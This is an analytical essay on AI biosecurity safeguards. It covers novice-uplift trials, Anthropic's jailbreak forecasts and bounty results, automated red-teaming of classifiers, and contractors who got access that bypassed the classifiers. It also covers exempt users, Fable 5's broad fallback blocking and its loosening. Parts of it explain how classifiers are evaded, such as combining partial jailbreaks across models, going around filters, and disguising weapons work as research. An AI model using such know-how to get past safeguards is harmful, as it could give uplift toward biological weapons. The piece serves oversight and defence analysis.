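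The main result is that novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly compared with novices who had only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic had also used to test its safeguards, novices averaged 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them. Expert virologists without models averaged 22.2%.

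Zhang and colleagues also came closest to measuring how long help remains useful. Participants recorded their best answer every 30 minutes. On most of the task sets, scores kept rising for people with models and stayed roughly flat for people without them. More time with a model therefore seems to have helped, which gives some support to the idea that sustained help matters. But these participants had models throughout, so it is unknown how well they would have done if they had lost access after the first half-hour and worked from their notes.

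On most of the task sets with comparable data, however, the best model working alone outscored the novices who were using models. On one molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices 25.3%, even though the models answered from a single prompt. For questions like these, one well-written prompt can get better answers than a novice gets in an hour and a half of conversation with a model. The clearest exception was a general knowledge benchmark, on which assisted novices beat every model. Some of its questions were available online in full, though, and a few participants had found them.

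Models made no clear difference on the longest task, which took up to 13 hours. Participants scored 53.4% with a model and 58.2% without one. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed most of the models' advantage. If so, a good document can sometimes replace hours of access to a model, and a plan saved from one session might be such a document.

Zhang and colleagues reported that 89.6% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure is weak evidence about the ASL-3 safeguards because it comes from participants' written comments, most of the models they used were not Opus 4, and public benchmarks leave out the most hazardous questions.

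### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Someone with a plan or a correct answer still has to do the laboratory work needed to make a weapon. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how well novices could do such work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They received safety training but no technical guidance, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use.

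Very few people in either group completed the three core tasks, and far fewer than anyone had expected.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The observed completion rates gave Hong and colleagues only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

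Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On the easiest core task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked within the tasks. An analysis designed after the trial estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

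Differences within that range compound over a long project. If a project had five independent tasks and a model multiplied the chance of success on each by 1.4, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold. At the low end of the range, that chance would fall by nearly four-fifths. Real tasks are not independent, but the calculation shows how little one can infer from the trial about a complete project. The researchers also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous workflow.

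Participants who had a model for weeks sent it an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 over the whole trial if they kept this up in every session. Anthropic had assumed only "dozens of queries". Novices in a laboratory seem to ask for continual help when they can get it, and having to rely on a jailbreak that worked on only a few questions would have disrupted this considerably.

Participants who asked for help didn't necessarily need it, though. Among those with models, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at the easiest core task. This only slightly weakens the case that novices need sustained help, because the estimate is imprecise and people who are struggling may ask more questions. Participants with models became less confident in them between the second week and the eighth, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped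 them.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Models helped much more on a computer than in a laboratory. The question of why is part of an older dispute about tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by watching and practising and that text conveys poorly. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that such skill is hard to acquire and pass on, even for states with money and materials. If she is right, a chatbot removes only some of the obstacles to building a bioweapon.

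Other researchers think that models could lower this barrier. Hong and colleagues cite Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, among those who worry that interactive help could teach novices dual-use skills. In 2023, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which non-scientists used chatbots to find dual-use information, but it had no comparison group. Zhang and colleagues cite Ouagrham-Gormley's work on the importance of expertise and tacit knowledge, but conclude from their own results that models may be "materially lowering" that barrier. Their evidence about tacit knowledge is thin, because every task in their study took place on a computer. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* suggests that one of the main published benchmarks may likewise not measure practical laboratory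 knowledge well.

The laboratory trial offers some support to each side. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches some techniques better than text does. Those videos need not count as uplift from AI, because people could already watch demonstrations online in 2023. But tacit skill was a smaller obstacle than experts had expected in the core task that proved easiest. They had thought it would be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it without one.

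On one of the harder tasks, part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These are errors of written knowledge, which better models can correct. By late 2026, at least 11 of the 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested succeeded in more than 80% of their attempts at a related design task on a computer. A novice repeating the laboratory trial with such models might get further, but no published laboratory trial has tested novices with models from 2026. Reflection AI said it was in the early stages of running such trials.

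How well a narrow safeguard works depends on which side of this dispute is right. If novices mostly fail for lack of hands-on skill, a written plan will not be enough, and they will need a model's help each time something goes wrong. Anthropic's focus on sustained access would then be well chosen. If they mostly fail because they lack correct written information, they could collect much of it in one good session and keep it.

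### The comparison nobody has made

A trial could test this directly by giving one group the model for the whole project, a second group the model for two days and then only the notes it had taken, and a third group no model at all. If the second group did nearly as well as the first, Anthropic's decision to set aside threats from short sessions would look mistaken.

Such a trial would be expensive. If about 6% of people complete the work without help, each group would need roughly 350 people, by a standard calculation, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Three groups would total more than 1,000 people, each needing weeks of laboratory time. Researchers could use fewer people by counting intermediate stages, as Hong and colleagues did, or by choosing easier tasks. They could also give some participants a plan that somebody else had written with a model, to test how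 far a plan alone can take a novice.

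## May 2025 to 2026: how the safeguards and their assumptions held up

When Anthropic launched the ASL-3 safeguards, it forecast how often they would fail and said it would watch for evidence that its assumptions were wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February 2026, gave the first full comparison of those expectations with what had happened. It reviewed all the company's models and replaced the earlier safeguards report. A second Risk Report, published on August 14, covered events up to July 15.

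By February 2026 the ASL-3 safeguards covered at least four models, including Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model Anthropic had released. The company still had not established that any of them had crossed the capability threshold. It had first applied the safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, and now required them for every model roughly as capable or more so. It reserved its expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might need less protection.

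| | Expected or planned in May 2025 | Reported in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly known universal jailbreaks | Available on 10–20% of days, or less | None known since launch |
| Repairs | Often 1 to 10 days, sometimes weeks or months | Slower than hoped for jailbreaks found privately |
| Offline monitoring of traffic | One of the layers of defence | De-emphasised |
| Highest bounty | $26,000 | $45,000 |
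| Users exempt from the guards | Vetted organisations with an established relationship | Up to 10,000 people at one company, a few hundred others, and cleared US government users |

### A clean public record and slow repairs

Anthropic knew of no publicly known universal jailbreak against the guards since their launch. The firms it pays to search the deep and dark web had not found one in private spaces either. Bounty participants and outside red-teamers found jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. In limited testing, most of these jailbreaks seemed to make the model's answers worse, sometimes substantially.

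The forecast had allowed for 28 to 56 days with a public jailbreak over those nine months, and Anthropic knew of none. That is better than it had predicted, but nine months is a short time to observe rare events. If public jailbreaks appeared at random once every three months on average, the chance of seeing none in nine months would still be about 5%. A much higher rate is therefore unlikely, but the record is consistent with both one jailbreak every four months and one every four years. At a rate of one every three months, with each taking ten days to repair, a working jailbreak would be online about 11% of the time, which is within the forecast range. All of this assumes that Anthropic would have noticed each public jailbreak.

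Anthropic wrote that the privately found jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It did not say how long, but promised to return to the subject in its next report. A single public jailbreak that remained unfixed for two months would have exceeded the forecast's whole allowance for the period.

Anthropic might fix a public jailbreak faster than a private one. It said its response depends on whether a jailbreak is widely known, how well it works, what a fix would cost and how much the fix would affect legitimate users. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before it deploys a significant change to the classifiers, which probably delays some fixes. Retraining a classifier took less than an hour in the early research, but checking that the new one is no weaker elsewhere can take much longer.

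Fixing a jailbreak slowly still carries some risk, even if the jailbreak is kept private. Anthropic observed that many of the jailbreaks exploited overlapping weaknesses, so fixing a known jailbreak may also block others that nobody has reported. The overlap also gives attackers several ways to find a weakness before it is fixed.

### Why "none known" is weaker than "none exists"

Anthropic counts a jailbreak as publicly known if someone can readily find it by searching the internet for a term like "jailbreak", so a method that circulates in a closed group does not count. Anthropic depends on its contractors to get into such groups, and it acknowledged that they may have found nothing only because they had not reached the right places.

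The bounty also requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and more than 100 of them were active in an average month. Some of the people most capable of finding a universal jailbreak have therefore agreed not to publish one. This is good for safety, because a novice cannot copy a method that only Anthropic has seen. But it makes the absence of public jailbreaks weaker evidence that few weaknesses exist, since that absence is partly due to skilled people reporting their discoveries privately.

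The increase in the top reward is similarly hard to interpret. In 2025, Anthropic justified a maximum of $26,000 as $520 an hour for about 50 hours of skilled work. At the same rate, $45,000 would pay for about 87 hours. Jailbreaks may have become harder to find, or Anthropic may have wanted to attract better attackers and outbid other buyers.

Anthropic's own automated testing provided stronger evidence that the bounty misses weaknesses. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) planned to make its internal red-teaming better than its bounty at finding jailbreaks. It reasoned that it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate. It declared the goal complete in October 2026. The new system attacked three generations of the production biology classifiers, using the same eight questions that bounty participants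 had faced between April and September. Fable 5, with its much broader biology filter, was released during that period. Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission for each combination of question and classifier. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

Anthropic compared results one question at a time, and a different attack could have won each comparison, so this result does not show that the system found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic also judged its own system and had not yet published the details. Still, even after months of paid effort, the best human submissions had left room for improvement on nearly every question. If the bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in that time, that would not have shown that none could be found.

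Automation also changes what the human hours that Anthropic's researchers had used to compare generations of safeguards mean. A defence that takes an expert 100 hours to break may deter a novice who has to do the work personally, but it is less of an obstacle if software can do most of that work over a weekend. Anthropic can run such a system first and fix the weaknesses it finds, but a capable attacker could eventually build something similar. In the roadmap, Anthropic said it would keep its protections at least as rigorous as they were in February 2026, but could not assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

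### What government testers found

Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), each attacked several versions of the classifiers on models such as Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic deployed them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that their key findings helped the company improve its defences. The deployed classifiers had therefore already been through several rounds of expert attack and repair, and Anthropic's record after launch excludes the weaknesses it fixed before then.

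AISI was still finding new jailbreaks in 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz concluded from the August Risk Report that AISI does "a much better job" of finding them than Anthropic's other channels. But he doubted that its testers were anywhere near the limit of what a capable attacker could find.

If he is right, a bounty with 100 active participants a month was missing weaknesses that one government team could find, so it is a poor guide to what a skilled and well-funded group could do. This matters less for the novices whom ASL-3 is meant to stop, because they are not going to repeat AISI's work and benefit from an expert's jailbreak only if the expert publishes or sells it. Anthropic's clean public record is still fairly good evidence about that narrower risk.

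Anthropic's automated system might now find more than AISI does, but the published comparison does not settle this, since it used only bounty submissions.

### The layer that Anthropic de-emphasised

Anthropic also planned to look for jailbreaks in ordinary traffic, as one of the four layers of defence it set out in October 2024. A small, cheap model would scan past conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model for detailed analysis. The results would help Anthropic detect new jailbreaks and retrain the real-time classifiers. In May 2025, it still described this offline monitoring as a way to identify jailbreaks in use and measure how often people discovered new ones.

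By February 2026, Anthropic had "de-emphasized this measure" because it had not found it "actionable enough to prioritize". Anthropic did not elaborate, but a plausible explanation is that slower classifiers mostly flag ambiguous conversations, such as those of biology students and vaccine researchers, and reviewers have no good way to decide what to do about them. If so, the change may have been a sensible use of staff time.

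However, several parts of the 2025 argument had depended on monitoring. It was one of the few defences against an expert who finds a jailbreak and tells nobody, and it was a way to notice someone asking a long series of harmless-looking questions. Anthropic had also supported its forecast by saying that it would very likely notice if jailbreaks became much more common than expected. With less attention to how people use the model, it would mainly notice jailbreaks that someone reported, posted online or tried to sell, and could miss a person who quietly used one for three months.

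The de-emphasised work did not necessarily stop, and Anthropic continued other checks. It still monitored customers exempt from the guards, watched for leaked credentials, and regularly sent identical test prompts to its own platform and to Amazon's and Google's to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on each.

Anthropic also seems to have regained some interest in reviewing past traffic. In May 2026, it announced a major project to change, for safety reasons, how long it keeps data from certain future models. By January 2027, it wants a system that can investigate patterns of misuse across many users with little or no human help. Its initial work on that system concerns cyberattacks, so any benefit for preventing biological weapons misuse will probably come later.

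### Exemptions for thousands of people

Manual vetting looked practical in 2025 because few organisations were expected to need an exemption. The number of people allowed to use the models without the guards has since grown considerably. According to Anthropic, one major life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. A few hundred other users also had them in February 2026.

For the US government, Anthropic offers a version of Claude on classified Amazon networks and is willing to provide it without the guards to any authorised user, as far as capacity allows. Anthropic noted that millions of people hold the relevant clearances. These users go through extensive government vetting and work on isolated networks from approved locations, so they are probably harder to impersonate than a private company's employees.

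Anthropic tightened its rules for companies in November 2025. Exemptions at large organisations now cover individual employees who can show a need, rather than the whole organisation. Anthropic also began to assess whether an organisation's work, or its intended use of Claude, could substantially increase the risk of harm. But it still reviews security for the organisation as a whole, so it relies heavily on employers to know their own staff.

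The number of exempt people matters because an exempt account is more useful to an attacker than any jailbreak. It works on every question, keeps working and does not degrade the answers. With 10,000 exempt employees, even if each had only a one-in-10,000 chance per year of misusing their access or having it stolen, there would be one such case a year on average. Very few thieves would want a biological weapon, and Anthropic judged this route unlikely, "though not implausible". It expected to grant more exemptions over time and said its vetting would have to keep improving.

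This growth is partly a result of the classifiers' success. When classifiers reliably block dual-use biology, more scientists have a reason to ask for an exemption, and each exemption makes preventing misuse depend more on vetting and less on the classifiers.

### Eleven months with the filters off

The largest gap that Anthropic disclosed in its biology safeguards required no jailbreak. Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers, and it uses this feedback in its work on the models. From May 2025 until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any of these conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the August Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

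The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic could find suspicious conversations later only by returning to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even attackers in CB-1, Anthropic's 2026 category for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

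After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have been dual-use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

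Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This reasoning relies on the same premise as the focus on universal jailbreaks, that a novice needs sustained help. But someone can get sustained help through many short conversations, and the figures imply an average of about 2,660 exchanges per person. The review of every message is better evidence, though it would have been less likely to flag a project divided into harmless-looking questions.

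In May 2025, Anthropic had expected the guards to fail rarely, but for one group of 50,000 people they were off for eleven months. This counts against the assumption that attackers would have to defeat the guards, though not directly against the forecast about public jailbreaks, because the public could not use this route. The February report had missed the gap because, as Anthropic later wrote, it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The regular tests covered the places where customers use Claude, across Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google.

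In April 2026, Anthropic learned of a second failure from an outsider. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, and used it to run models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which ran without the biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access had been open for several weeks.

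In August, Anthropic revised its February assessment of its models' risk from "very low" to "low", and said the feedback gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. Mowshowitz concluded from this that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, there was a good chance they had gone around them without needing a jailbreak. Red-teaming cannot measure that risk, because red-teamers test classifiers that are switched on.

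### How version 3 of the RSP restated the goal

Anthropic rewrote the RSP in the same month as the first Risk Report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, which are set out in the roadmap. It calls the roadmap's goals ambitious but achievable, and says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company. GovAI's outside review, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, points out that the goals are not hard commitments.

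The recommendation for known chemical and biological weapons applies to models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. The developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using its products or stealing its model weights. Anthropic says this will probably require restrictions on the model's behaviour, quick detection of misuse, or both. The developer also needs a strong case that these measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking".

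The previous policy's phrase, "robust to persistent attempts", left open whether a single successful attack would count as a failure of the safeguards. The new wording uses "reliably" and "sustainably" to describe the attacker's success, so a jailbreak that works on only one question or for one afternoon does not qualify. This wording is close to how Anthropic interpreted the previous policy in 2025.

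This makes the policy clearer and more honest than leaving readers to expect protection against every harmful answer. But it also removes a standard that critics could use. In 2025 they could argue that Anthropic had chosen a lenient reading of an ambiguous rule. Now anyone who wants stricter safeguards has to argue that the rule itself is wrong. Anthropic still uses the old phrase in the roadmap to describe the aim of its ASL-3 protections.

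The requirement about harm is broader than the phrase about jailbreaking. A safeguard might prevent sustained circumvention and still leave a novice significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, if that person could get enough help from a single session. The requirement also applies when nobody has jailbroken anything, as with the contractors' unfiltered access. Giving 50,000 people an unguarded model makes it harder for a developer to argue that none of them has become more dangerous. Anthropic had not considered the contractors when it concluded in February that it met the standard.

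Anthropic was also no more certain of its premise about single sessions. In February, it repeated that it had no confident view on how much a novice could gain from one session, though it still expected sustained help to be far more useful. Mowshowitz agreed that repeated use probably raises the risk more, but objected that a single exchange could also give substantial uplift to an attacker who faces only one or a few bottlenecks. He attributed to the August report the argument that the models' poor strategic judgement makes this unlikely. He was not persuaded, because an attacker might be missing a specific piece of knowledge and not need a strategy.

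Outsiders have slightly more power to check such arguments than they did in 2025. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. The Trust had not requested one for the August report. The Next Web listed such a review first among the things that could settle the remaining doubts.

### OpenAI and the other developers

Anthropic now gives two risk ratings. One describes the risk its models add to that from other developers' models. The other describes the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In February, Anthropic rated both "very low but not negligible". The second rating partly serves the same purpose as the old comparison with the tools of 2023, because a rival's weaker safeguards cannot lower it.

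OpenAI has adopted a broadly similar defence. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its announcement of the new policy, that some other companies had introduced bioweapons classifiers similar to its own, and linked to the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. Anthropic presented this as a sign that the RSP had encouraged other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards. Stein-Perlman had noted that OpenAI's safeguards, like Anthropic's, mainly concerned biological weapons.

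Two companies can use the same kind of classifier but make different choices about which biology to block and which breaches to treat as serious. Those two choices are also separate, so a company could block a wide range of laboratory questions and still worry only about universal jailbreaks, or block very little and investigate every leak.

Differences between companies also create a weakness that neither would detect by testing only its own model. Suppose an attacker has a partial jailbreak for each of two models, and each jailbreak unlocks a random 60% of the questions in a project. Neither is close to universal, but together they would unlock about 84% of the questions. The real figure would be lower if both models' safeguards are strongest on the hardest questions, and higher if the companies block different questions. A bounty that scores attacks on one company's model cannot measure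 this combined coverage, and monitoring by either company would show only part of the project.

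## June to December 2026: blocking most of biology, then narrowing again

In June 2026, Anthropic greatly widened the range of biology it blocked, but only on its most capable public model. It had built the ASL-3 safeguards to stop novices from making known weapons, and it widened the block because it now also worried about expert teams designing new ones. It still judged its defences by whether attackers could find universal jailbreaks.

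### Novel weapons in February 2026

Anthropic calls this second category CB-2. Its February Risk Report described the attackers as moderately resourced groups, such as teams with expert support, and the weapons as potentially far more destructive than COVID-19. A capable enough model would help such a group form hypotheses and improve its designs, somewhat as a team of world-class scientists would.

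The ASL-3 classifiers did not target all the ways such a group might use a model. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give substantial help with novel weapons, so its only safeguard in this category was to keep testing new models. It also worried that blocking every relevant use could slow beneficial research in the life sciences, and it was not sure that any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm.

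This worry is more serious for novel weapons than for known ones. A filter for known weapons can start from a short list of prohibited topics, but nobody can list the features of a weapon that does not exist yet. A filter for novel weapons would have to cover general methods of biological design, which drug developers also use.

Evidence was mixed on whether Opus 4.6 was too weak to pose the higher level of risk. The model scored 0.603 on a test of creative biology on which people with PhDs averaged 0.14, though Anthropic considered the test a weak signal. In a trial on a demanding virology task, PhD-level experts using the model produced plans with an average of 5.6 critical failures, above the 1.8 Anthropic needed to rule out the higher level of risk. Red-teamers found that the model made research faster and broader but did not consistently produce new ideas. Anthropic rated the risk as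 low, with substantial uncertainty.

### What changed with Fable 5

In June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, had some of them removed. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that it had long blocked a narrow selection of bioweapons queries but was "no longer certain that blocking this narrow selection is enough". It was concerned that well-resourced attackers would seek help with very risky research and that models had become better at real scientific tasks.

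Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but its *System Card* (2026) for the two models called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

These findings are compatible only because Anthropic had changed how it defined the threshold. In February, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" an expert-backed team. By June, under version 3.3 of the RSP, a model met the threshold only if it could "functionally substitute" for the rare specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to novel weapons, and a model can help a team a great deal without replacing those specialists. Under the February wording, it would have been hard for Anthropic to find significant uplift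 and still place Mythos 5 below the threshold, unless it expected the resulting weapons to be less destructive than the category required. The newer wording is easier to test, because evaluators can compare generalists who have the model with specialists, but it is harder for a model to meet.

Anthropic's strongest evidence of CB-2 capabilities came from such a comparison. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease with help from Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

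Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that explanation, since if specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. But six teams are too few to establish that explanation. No team worked without the model, so the figure for time saved is only the graders' estimate.

The launch post's main example is a less convincing reason to treat Fable 5 differently from earlier models. Using reasoning alone, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble correctly, a task that matters in gene therapy. But according to the system card, every model tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward beat the same baseline, and Anthropic had released several of those models with only the narrow biology block. Mythos 5 stood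 out mainly because it kept performing well when testers gave it potentially misleading training data.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 mostly because it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and its strategic judgement was poor. For example, it sometimes carried out plans in which it had already found flaws. These are good reasons to think that the model could not replace a leading expert, but weaker reasons to think that it could not help one, because an expert team can discard bad ideas and supply its own judgement.

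### Why the narrow filter suits expert attackers badly

Anthropic's argument for targeting universal jailbreaks had depended on the limitations of novices, which a team of experts does not share. Such a team may need help with only a few difficult steps, knows what to ask for, and can check the answers.

Anthropic wrote in its August post on Fable 5's biology safeguards that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like normal research. A filter that screens for signs of weapons work will often miss requests disguised this way. Anthropic also cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

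The filter on Fable 5 therefore depended much less on signs of intent. It sent nearly everyone's biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, whatever their purpose.

### How fallback differs from refusal

Anthropic calls this fallback. In the Claude apps, it works as follows, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*:

1. Classifiers check each request to Fable 5, along with everything else the model reads, such as files and search results.
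2. If a classifier fires, the app sends the same request to a model in the weaker Opus line.
3. Opus answers in the same conversation, and a notice tells the user that the model has changed.
4. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Fable 5's classifiers may then fire again, because the original request is still in the conversation.
5. Opus has safeguards of its own, so it may block the request too.

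A refusal would end the process at the second step. Users can choose something close to this by turning off automatic switching, which makes the conversation pause instead. Developers using the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they set up a fallback.

A refusal leaves a legitimate user with no answer, whereas fallback gives them an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic could therefore accept many more false positives with fallback than with refusals. Fallback also partly addresses Anthropic's February worry about science. A biologist who had used Claude Opus 4.8 in May could still use it in June, and missed only the improvement from Fable 5. For some people that improvement was large. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had made its own protein designers about ten times faster at parts of drug design.

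Fallback similarly limits what attackers gain. They can still get Opus's help, but not the extra help the stronger model could give.

Anthropic also charges for biology requests that the classifiers block before Fable 5 has written anything. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, but at $10 per million input tokens, retrying 10,000 times with 1,000 tokens each would cost $100, which would not deter a well-funded team. Legitimate researchers also pay when the classifiers block them by mistake.

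### The ASL-3 safeguards under the broad block

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 classifiers on Fable 5 and added the broader ones. It wrote in the system card that all its recent frontier models have the ASL-3 classifiers, which it now described as covering harmful chemical uses as well as biological ones. Opus 4.8 was the first fallback model, and Opus 5 later replaced it for biology. Anthropic places Opus 5 in CB-1, the category for known weapons, but not in CB-2.

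The narrow scope therefore survives on the weaker model. The table shows roughly how the layers treat different requests.

| Request | Fable 5 in June | Fable 5 after August | Opus as the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday health and school biology | Mostly goes to Opus | Fable 5 mostly answers | Answers |
| Dual-use research, such as toxicology or molecular design | Goes to Opus | A large fraction goes to Opus | Often answers, though its own safeguards may block some |
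| Help with known biological weapons | Classifiers aim to block it | Classifiers aim to block it | ASL-3 classifiers aim to block it |

Anthropic also continued to judge how serious a breach was by how universal the jailbreak was. In the launch post, it wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. That passage was about cybersecurity, but Anthropic had applied the same reasoning to biology in 2025.

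The broad block gives little protection against the most capable of the attackers who prompted it. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model's weights. The company did not think states were prioritising such attempts.

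In February, Anthropic recommended that the industry protect models above the CB-2 threshold well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak them reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Because Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below that threshold, it could release the model with its existing ASL-3 security without contradicting its own recommendation.

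### The cost in ordinary questions

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards combined triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average is a poor measure of the effect on people who work in biology, because Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

The block was unpopular from the start. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that AI researchers objected when they learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of biology questions that triggered the switch was sometimes comically broad. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking had become a running joke, and that some users said harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

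Anthropic had expected many false positives. It wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, and estimated that waiting for better classifiers would delay the release by weeks or months. The June block was therefore broad partly because of what Anthropic considered dangerous and partly because it could not build a more precise block in time.

### The August rewrite

Anthropic explained the August 7 revision in terms of a safety margin, meaning the requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution even though they are very likely harmless. A classifier that cannot distinguish a medical question from dual-use research needs a wide margin. Anthropic described harmless uses in detail in the classifier's list, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It could then narrow the margin without changing its view of which biology was dangerous.

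In Anthropic's testing, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. If the old one had blocked 95 of every 100 biology questions, the new one would block about 14. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study biology, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work.

A month later, however, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the 85% only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions could be roughly right if such requests had made up most of the fallbacks. In that case the average would be a poor measure of how much researchers gained, and their gain was probably small. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

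Anthropic also said it had verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use content. It did not publish how often the classifier missed such content, so outsiders cannot tell whether reducing false positives made the classifier easier to evade.

After the rewrite, the block was still much broader than the ASL-3 one. For example, it covered drug design, which the 2025 safeguards were never meant to stop.

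### Access for vetted scientists

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it promised that "in the coming weeks" some biomedical researchers could use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The access programme took longer than that. Anthropic wrote in *Claude accelerates protein design* that its most capable model still blocked research tasks in the life sciences and that an access programme was one of its highest priorities.

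On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and announced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it had developed with the US government. It had already enrolled the first participants, and only US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 then. Anthropic had earlier spoken of removing the biology safeguards for these users, but it now offered a version designed for professional research.

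Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5, but Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that it too fell short of CB-2. The company gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

Vetting is harder for this threat than for the one ASL-3 addresses. A novice who wants to build a known weapon will usually lack a laboratory, an employer in the field and a research record. A state-backed team may have all of these, so credentials are less useful for distinguishing it from legitimate applicants. Working with the government may help if officials can recognise front organisations that a company would miss.

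Anthropic also began keeping data from Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This makes it easier to notice a team working intensively for a few weeks, but most records from the start of a three-month project would be gone before it ended.

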